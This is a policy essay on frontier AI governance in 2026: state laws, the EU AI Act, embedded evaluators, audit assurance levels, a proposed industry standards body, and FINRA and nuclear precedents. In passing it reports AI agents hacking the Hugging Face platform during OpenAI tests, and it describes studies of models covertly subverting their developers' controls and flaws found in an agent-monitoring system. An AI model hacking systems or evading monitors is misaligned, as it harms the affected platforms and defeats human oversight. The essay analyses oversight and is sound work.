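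Discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, could be at least as valuable. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, Myrow (2026) reports that Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, thinks discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that this depends on the parties not settling before trial. The records might also show whether OpenAI's staff thought their framework required them to stop the tests, which outsiders have not been able to determine.

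The claim about misleading statements depends on what OpenAI told the public, so this kind of claim gives companies an incentive to write vague frameworks that promise less. A vague framework is no defence to the nuisance claim, which depends on whether OpenAI's testing endangered the public. But a court judging a nuisance has no agreed standard for safe testing, and it usually hears the case after something has gone wrong.

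### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Other states have followed California's approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as all concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 set a minimum standard by banning developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have applied whatever the developer had promised, although the meaning of "unreasonable" would have been open to dispute in court. Legislators and the governor then agreed to rewrite the act on the model of SB 53 and dropped the ban. The act now mostly requires companies to keep their own commitments, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than SB 53's,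 at 72 hours, and fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual independent audit from 2028. An auditor could catch a breach that no employee reports, so the audits should make companies' promises riskier to break. They would help less where a promise commits a company to little. If the auditor checks only whether a company followed its framework, company B from the earlier example could pass every year. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend that auditors also judge a company against regulations and the industry's best practices, which would give them a standard to measure B against.

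| Law | Stage reached | Outside check it requires | Minimum level of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None; the company describes its use of third parties | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | State oversight of disclosures | None after the rewrite |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | Annual independent audit | Apparently none |
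| European Union, AI Act | Commission can fine providers since August 2026 | Outside evaluation under the Code, with exceptions | A general duty to reduce systemic risks |

Some legislators evidently doubt that the state laws are enough. In September 2026 Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, joined Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois in asking the leading companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They cited the Hugging Face attack as a warning. California has also considered two bills on outside assessors, SB 813 and AB 1405.

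The European Union goes further than the three states. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks and to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". These duties apply whatever a company writes in its framework. A company that refuses to sign the Code of Practice must show compliance another way.

The Code still leaves companies to define their own risk tiers and to explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. But it sets some minimum requirements for the process, such as its rules on outside evaluation, and a signatory cannot remove these by amending its framework.

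Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and require a provider to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing to supply information, so one that answered a formal request with only public material would take a considerable risk.

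Company B would be in a weaker position under these rules than in California. The Commission could ask for the results of the novice trial, see that attackers got past the filters in 3% of attempts, and conclude that B had not adequately reduced the risk. B could not just answer that its framework called for "appropriate" measures, because the Commission would be applying the Act rather than the framework. But the Commission would still have to decide what counts as adequate, and much of the evidence would come from the companies' own tests and the industry's best practices. There is no public sign so far that the Commission has fined a developer under these powers.

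## Who checks the companies, and how independent are they?

A law that requires companies to keep their promises does little good unless someone can check whether they did. A few private organisations and two government institutes do most of the outside checking of frontier models. For now they work mostly at the companies' invitation, though Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. How far their reports can be trusted depends on who pays for the work, what the examiners see, who chooses the questions, and whether the company can withhold the findings.

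### The evaluators and their terms

METR surveys companies' frameworks, tests their models and reviews their risk reports. It takes no payment for this work, according to METR's *Featured Research*, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and the tokens (units of use) to run them. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, more than twenty times the FMF's revenue for the 2025 financial year. No developer can therefore threaten METR's budget, but a developer can refuse it access in future, which would leave METR with much less to report.

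The terms of outside evaluations vary. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) tested the model on its own set of software tasks. OpenAI gave METR the final version, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. METR disclosed these terms at the top of the post so readers could take them into account, but readers couldn't tell what METR would have written without them.

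METR got better terms for a pilot study of the risk that AI agents working inside AI companies would deliberately cause harm. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies decided which non-public evidence it could disclose, but METR wrote that they had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also states that, apart from exceptions it marks, the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions, which tells readers whether the redactions mattered even though they can't see what was removed.

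When METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports, it judges an argument that Anthropic wrote, so Anthropic largely decides which questions are examined. For the first review, in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. The reviews can be harsh. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's section on automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its model, and METR thought the survey's sample, questions and framing made it weak evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic still had METR review its next report, which is some evidence that evaluators do not automatically lose access when they criticize a company.

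Apollo Research studies whether models covertly work against their developers. It has done much of this research jointly with OpenAI, including tests of training methods meant to prevent such behaviour. This collaboration gives Apollo unusual knowledge of OpenAI's systems, but Apollo may also have to judge methods it helped develop or test.

OpenAI described how it generally works with outside assessors in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). According to Stan Ventures' summary, OpenAI offers assessors money or subsidised computing that never depends on a favourable result, and reviews drafts only to keep out proprietary or risky information. Such payment can still influence assessors who want another contract, because OpenAI decides whom to rehire.

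The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, are publicly funded and work through agreements with developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that by May 2026 CAISI had agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI that let it evaluate models before and after release. According to Brundage and colleagues, the two institutes have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

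Government institutes can be independent of industry and still be subject to politics. CAISI renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI action plan. The public learns about some of the institutes' findings only through the developers. In answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI wrote that it reports the findings of outside testers, including both institutes, in its system cards "where possible and relevant". OpenAI therefore decides which findings are relevant enough to include in those cards.

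OpenAI has also started advising outside evaluators on their methods. In May 2026 it published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, which recommends ways to design valid tests. OpenAI hopes the playbook will "help inform emerging standards". The company has run enough evaluations to know where they go wrong, but if evaluators adopt the playbook as a standard, OpenAI will have helped write the rules for testing itself and other developers.

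### Embedded evaluators

Most external testing used to begin when a model was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on how a company runs its systems, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

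On 12 September 2026 Amodei pledged that Anthropic would admit such embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would too, with "employee-like access". Amodei thought evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Both companies then signed the White House accord, which also calls for outside auditors.

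Anthropic and OpenAI were less generous when negotiating contracts. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing unnamed people, that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Proposals included having company staff watch evaluators at work and barring an evaluator from embedding at two developers at once. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports.

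By December the two companies had announced these arrangements:

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
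| Faculty | Anthropic | Model behaviour, including adversarial tests | Its parent company, Accenture, is a business partner of Anthropic |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their alignment or controls | Regular contact only with employees OpenAI has authorised |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
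| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to the September promises. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic says it cannot veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly object to them without revealing what Anthropic removed. Anthropic reserves these terms for the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

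Anthropic's choice, Faculty, is less clearly independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that it already ran a joint business group with Accenture, Faculty's parent company. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. If Faculty reported something that hurt Anthropic's sales, the report could also hurt Accenture.

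OpenAI announced its first phase on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives a fuller account of what one evaluator agreed to:

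- its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks inside the company from early December;
- they can examine a handful of models, selected alignment evaluations and many transcripts;
- OpenAI pays for computing and equipment, but Transluce accepts no fee;
- Transluce can ask for more access and will publish which requests OpenAI approved or declined;
- OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request redactions of non-public information;
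- disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also gets the full report.

Transluce itself writes that this is not comparable to employee-level access. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may matter most. If Transluce found something alarming in a prototype like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, the committee would learn of it, but Transluce could not tell the public.

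Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an arrangement that places six Apollo researchers inside OpenAI for four months. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because sharing it is technically infeasible, but not merely because it is unfavourable. If an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo researcher something in conversation, such as that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

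Critics were disappointed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It also has a process for assessors to ask to talk to other employees.

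Employees may be reluctant to talk even when they are allowed to. Shortly before the pilots, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Even if OpenAI is right, the dispute might make an engineer hesitate to volunteer a concern to Apollo.

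thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots and the choice of partners, but points out that none of the four addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An outside finding on whether OpenAI obeyed its Critical rule over the summer will therefore have to come from somewhere else, perhaps from California's lawsuit.

Access also achieves little without enough people and time to use it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first allowed the investigators of the Hugging Face attack only two of their six days on site. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had far worse judgement than human researchers.

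A pilot in July and August had stricter publication terms than later ones. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. It also reports that the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Readers of the summary therefore could not tell whether OpenAI had removed only details that would help someone evade the system.

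### What would count as an audit

Whether any of this counts as an audit depends on the definition. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party work to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep, secure access to non-public information. Suppose a company claims that its filters stop 97% of attempts to get help with a weapon. An auditor would verify the claim by checking that figure, but would also need a standard for how many attempts the filters should stop in order to evaluate them.

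Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. They also want auditors to examine the whole company, including its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. They say an audit's conclusions should carry an expiry condition, because a software update can make them misleading within days.

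They sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much an auditor has to take on trust:

| Level | What the auditor does | State of practice in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly examines a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The peak of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risk across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
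| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and verifies more of the company's systems and processes directly | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Gains enough confidence to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An auditor checking OpenAI's biology rule at the first level might repeat OpenAI's tests on a model the company supplied, and would have to trust that the company was releasing the same one. At the second level, the auditor might also interview the testers and read the Safety Advisory Group's records. At the fourth, the auditor would have to be sure that OpenAI had not hidden a more capable version or a test with unfavorable results.

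Most outside assessments did not reach even the first level, because they relied on public information and public products. METR's position inside Anthropic now has several features of the second level, including access to internal systems and a remit beyond a single model. OpenAI's pilots are harder to place, because they offer privileged access but only for narrow questions.

Staff of METR, Apollo, Transluce and SaferAI helped develop this scheme. They know the work well, but their organisations would gain if developers or governments required more of it.

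### When the audited company pays

An auditor who depends on a company for fees has a reason to go easy on it, because the company can hire someone else next year. Even if companies never ask for favourable reports, the auditors who stay in business will tend to be the ones whose clients are satisfied. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts prevent companies from shopping for lenient auditors, and that people wait before moving between auditing and industry in either direction. They also call for urgent work on forms of payment that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

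There is good experimental evidence that such changes can work, although it comes from factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) examines environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Highly polluting plants there had to choose and pay their own private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator.

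The researchers and the regulator took 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

- the regulator's scheme assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements;
- independent engineers revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements, which the study calls back-checks;
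- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The researchers arranged back-checks at these plants too, so they could compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, when the true figure was about 59%. Suspiciously many of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from the new scheme attracting more honest firms.

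Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. The experiment tested the rules as a package, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or the back-checks.

### What AI could borrow from Gujarat

Some of this would transfer fairly easily. Developers could pay a levy into a common fund controlled by a public body, and the fund could pay evaluators a fixed fee. A second team could repeat a random sample of the first team's tests. METR already avoids the problem by refusing fees, but Faculty accepts them, and commercial auditors could not realistically work unpaid.

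Random assignment would be harder to copy. It works when many auditors can do the same job, but the few organisations that can test frontier models have different skills, so a lottery might send a biology specialist to examine a company's monitoring software. It would also expose trade secrets to more outsiders, which the companies already worry about.

Back-checks work only if two competent people can repeat the measurement. Gujarat's engineers measured pollutants such as particulates with standard methods. METR, however, warned that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it handled the data. If a second team had obtained a different result, it would have been hard to tell an honest disagreement from a lenient test. An auditor whose pay depended on matching the back-check might also copy the other team's methods, including their mistakes.

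A greater difference is that the audits in Gujarat were compulsory and went to a regulator that could punish polluters. The plants presumably cut their pollution because accurate reports could now get them punished. OpenAI volunteered for its pilots and faces no automatic consequence if Apollo finds that the company's models subvert their controls. An accurate report could still lead to bad publicity, a lawsuit or action by OpenAI's board, but these are less predictable than a regulator enforcing a numerical limit.

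There is also no evidence that AI evaluators falsify their results as Gujarat's auditors did, and METR's criticism of Anthropic suggests that they don't. The more likely problem is that a developer restricts what evaluators can examine. Paying them from a common fund would not solve this, because even an evaluator with an independent income can report only on the models, records and employees it has access to.

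### Auditing a company against its own criteria

The state set Gujarat's pollution limits, so an honest auditor could expose a plant that exceeded them. If each plant had set its own limit, the same auditor might have truthfully certified nearly every plant.

Audits of AI companies often have this weakness. The Frontier Model Forum says one job of outside assessors is to confirm that a developer's evaluations match its "internal requirements". Such checks can catch mistakes and broken promises, and expecting them gives a company more reason to keep its word. But company B from the earlier example required "appropriate" measures for any model that gave novices "significant" help. A publicly funded auditor with full access and the right to publish everything could establish that B's experts had considered the trial and judged the help insignificant. The auditor could call that judgement foolish,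 but B would still have met its own criteria.

Brundage and colleagues recognise the problem. They want auditors to define their own measures where necessary, and write that auditing requires a meaningful set of standards that companies have strong incentives to meet. The regulations they envisage could come from outside the industry, but the industry best practices they also recommend would often come from the developers, partly through the FMF. If the developers had shaped these standards to suit themselves, an independent audit would not correct this, and a respected auditor's favourable report could make the standards look better than they were.

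## Could a self-regulatory body for AI work?

An audit is worth more when the audited company did not write the standard alone. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a common standard through a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members. Such organisations police American stockbrokers and inspect American nuclear plants. The chemical industry also promised to regulate itself, with much poorer results, so a lot depends on how the organisation is designed.

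### Hassabis's proposal

The plan began with Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, who posted a proposal on X in July 2026. He wanted a standards body with the backing of the US government, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). It could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation, and he compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. It would test the most powerful models before the public could use them. The main features were:

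- the industry would provide most of the money;
- independent members would hold a majority on the board;
- developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release;
- the review would later become compulsory.

Hassabis defended industry funding on practical grounds. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying the body would need enough money to attract "world-class technical talent" and pay for large-scale computing. The FMF, with revenue of $3 million a year, could not pay for much of either.

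Thirty days is about as long as the 20 business days the European Code of Practice allows testers. In that time, reviewers could repeat a company's biology tests and try to get past its filters. They would hardly have time to run a new laboratory trial with novices, and their review would come too late to prevent an incident during development, such as the Hugging Face attack.

The last feature on the list, compulsory review, matters most. While the review is voluntary, a company can skip it for fear of a bad result, or get a bad result and release the model anyway. A private body can't compel a developer that declines to join, so Hassabis's proposal depended from the start on a law or some other act of government to make the review compulsory.

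In August Hassabis stepped down from running Google's AI work, and he is now chair of Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). When Amodei published an essay in September calling for the industry to slow down, Hassabis endorsed it and referred to his own earlier proposal. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body that grew out of his idea.

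### What the three companies plan

Nine days later The Information reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Nearly everything known about SAFA comes from that one report, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the plans. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that The Next Web had not independently verified the report.

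The fullest summary is a Chinese one by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. SAFA would have four main functions:

- supporting outside tests of models before release;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- specifying how companies should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made;
- accrediting auditors and audit organisations.

The third function could reduce the vagueness of the companies' frameworks. If OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, SAFA, rather than OpenAI alone, could decide what counts as sufficient. But the companies would then be deciding together, and SAFA might choose a definition that all three already meet.

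The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI, the government's testing centre, already does some testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complex tests. They wanted SAFA to add its own, but nobody had yet worked out how the two would divide the work.

The group was also discussing candidates for chief executive or chair, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. The list also included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg. ETV Bharat reports that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, but some of the people on the list had reportedly not yet heard from anyone.

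The possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Few people know more about testing frontier models. But SAFA would accredit auditors, and METR might well want accreditation. Christiano would be advising on rules for a company whose foundation he helps govern. Either could recuse themselves from particular decisions, but the field is so small that SAFA would probably have trouble finding experts without such ties.

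### How the government dropped out

The companies had first wanted federal oversight. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled. 李 attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, while Stan writes that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both could be true. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

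On the available account, the three companies asked for a regulator and did not get one. They may have expected a regulator they had helped design to suit them, but the episode is still evidence against the simple charge that they designed SAFA to escape a regulator. Without that regulator, SAFA, as reported, lacks the feature that was supposed to make review compulsory.

By early December 2026, neither the companies nor any established news outlet had confirmed that SAFA had launched. No one had announced a chief executive, a list of members or a set of rules. The target date had not passed, and SAFA was still a plan. Its enforcement powers were the least developed part of that plan.

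### The White House Joint Commitment

In the meantime, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a narrower, one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" on 29 September. The White House also calls the document its accord on super intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text.

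It opens with the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. That wording fits Meta's position, since Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination and wants each company to answer for its own products. Four "layers" follow:

| Layer | What each company must do | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | How good "robust" controls have to be |
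| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Whether the team can stop a release |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work as intended | Who qualifies, who pays and what the public sees |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the team and the auditors, and see that the company fixes problems | What makes a committee "independent" |

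The first layer lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Its reference to models that hack looks like a response to the summer's incidents. The layer covers training as well as deployment, so it applies to the kind of test in which the Hugging Face attack began. In this respect, the accord is broader than a framework whose safeguards mostly apply at release.

The second and third layers share the weakness of any audit against a company's own criteria, because they check only whether the controls are "operating as intended". If a company intends its monitoring software to review one in a hundred of its agents' actions, an auditor can report that the software works as intended even when that is far too few to notice an attack.

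The companies also agree to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices, and they accept that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". They say they will carry out the controls and audits whether or not anyone requires them to.

National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force. It creates no penalties, names no agency to supervise compliance and sets no technical standards for the audits. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* finds that the commitments go little further than what the leading developers had already promised. That seems right for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had just pledged to admit embedded evaluators. But an outside auditor and a board committee could be a real change for Nvidia and xAI, which scored poorly on governance when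 SaferAI graded their frameworks.

The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) makes the best case for the accord. A company can choose its auditor without waiting for a government licence and can change its controls as its models change. But the company's promise is public, so the Federal Trade Commission might take action if the company broke it, much as the agency does with privacy policies. After an accident, an audit report would also help a court decide whether the company had been reckless or had missed something that nobody knew to look for.

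That argument has the same limit as California's SB 53, since a vague promise is hard to enforce. The Cato Institute itself asks which agency or document would determine whether controls are "robust". It also worries that, with no defined sanctions, an administration could use the accord as a pretext to punish a company it disliked for other reasons.

The White House added some dates after a meeting on 3 December. It announced that by 31 December the companies would form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for putting the controls in place, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports. The companies also committed to having "minimum internal standards" for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

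These deadlines make the accord easier to check, since a journalist can ask each company in January who its auditor is. But the companies are to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may start work with little to measure against. The word "internal" also suggests that each company will write its own standards.

### The Appia Foundation

SAFA and the accord both need criteria that an assessor can apply, and a third body, the Appia Foundation, is responsible for writing them. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the foundation's planned output as "open, modular specifications" that turn international standards and established frameworks into practical criteria for assessment. The specifications would cover models, the infrastructure they run on and the applications other companies build with them.

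Suppose a hospital wants to buy a diagnostic tool that a small firm has built on OpenAI's model and runs in another company's data centre. With common criteria, the hospital's assessor could reuse evidence that others had gathered about the model and the data centre, and concentrate on the tool, instead of investigating all three companies from scratch. OpenAI also hopes that a shared technical language will let institutions in different countries trust one another's assessments.

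This work is useful, and its conflicts of interest are less obvious than those in setting a risk threshold. But turning a standard into criteria still requires choices. If a standard calls for "adequate" testing before release, somebody has to decide whether one round by the company's own staff is adequate, and that decision could matter more than the standard itself. Where the "established frameworks" come from developers, the developers' choices could also carry over into the criteria. The post mentions no power to make anyone use Appia's specifications. It presents them as part of a wider effort that includes a durable American legal framework and a stronger CAISI, so OpenAI is not offering Appia as a substitute for government.

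### FINRA: a private body with public power

FINRA, the precedent Hassabis chose, is a private organisation only in a limited sense. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to a registered association, which in practice means FINRA. Its more than 3,000 member firms fund it through fees. Public representatives outnumber industry representatives on its board.

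Suppose a broker sells a pensioner bonds that are far too risky for her. FINRA can demand the firm's records, bring a case before a hearing panel, and fine the broker or bar him from the industry. He can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, and finally to a court. FINRA must also submit nearly every rule change to the SEC, which invites public comment and can reject the change. The SEC can amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative and remove FINRA's officers.

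The history of FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, shows why these powers matter. In the early 1990s the association both owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded there. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) examined 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares. Dealers could quote prices in eighths of a dollar, but for 70 of the shares they almost never used the odd eighths. This kept the gap between the buying and selling price at 25 cents or more, at customers' expense, and suggested the dealers were tacitly colluding.

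The SEC investigated and censured the association in 1996 for failing to enforce its rules against dealers who had too much influence over it. The association had to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement, and it gave non-industry members a majority on its board. The self-regulator had served its members at the public's expense. Christie and Schultz, two outsiders, found the evidence in price data, and the SEC had the authority to make the association change. If an AI body had no supervisor, no regulator could make it change, and researchers would have much less data than Christie and Schultz did.

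FINRA's present record is mixed. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) traces advisers' careers using FINRA's public database. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. Many who lost their jobs over misconduct found new ones in the industry within a year. Nobody knows how much misconduct there would be without FINRA, so these figures do not measure its effect. But outsiders can at least use its records to criticise it in detail.

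### INPO: inspection among peers

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) achieved more with less formal power. American utilities founded it in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The title of Rees's classic account, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the utilities' motive. Another serious accident at any plant might have turned the public and the government against all of them.

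INPO sends teams of its own staff and engineers from other utilities to each plant for about two weeks. They watch operators at work, interview staff and compare what they see with INPO's criteria. The plant then gets a confidential report and a rating from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO shows the ratings to the chief executives of all the utilities at an annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know that a failure there could lead to the closure of their own plants.

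Utilities faced financial pressure as well as embarrassment. The industry's mutual insurer considered INPO's ratings when setting premiums, and utilities needed the insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reinforced both pressures because it could shut a plant down.

Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO's influence depended on the regulator. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner that its recovery plans were inadequate and took its complaints to the board, and the company's top executives left. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the plant was closed and losing money.

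Safety improved in the years Rees studied. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and the utilities gained experience, so not all of the improvement was due to INPO. INPO's inspectors, like the NRC's, later missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

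INPO is also a poor model of external accountability. Its plant reports are confidential, on the theory that engineers speak more freely that way. The public has to trust the NRC, which at least has its own inspectors at every plant.

### Responsible Care: a code without sanctions

The chemical industry had a similar motive. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public trust in chemical companies collapsed. The American industry's trade association adopted the Responsible Care programme four years later. Members had to endorse a set of principles and work towards detailed codes on matters such as preventing pollution, handling waste and planning for emergencies. They reported their own progress. In the programme's first decade, no outsider had to verify their reports, and the association did not expel members for falling short.

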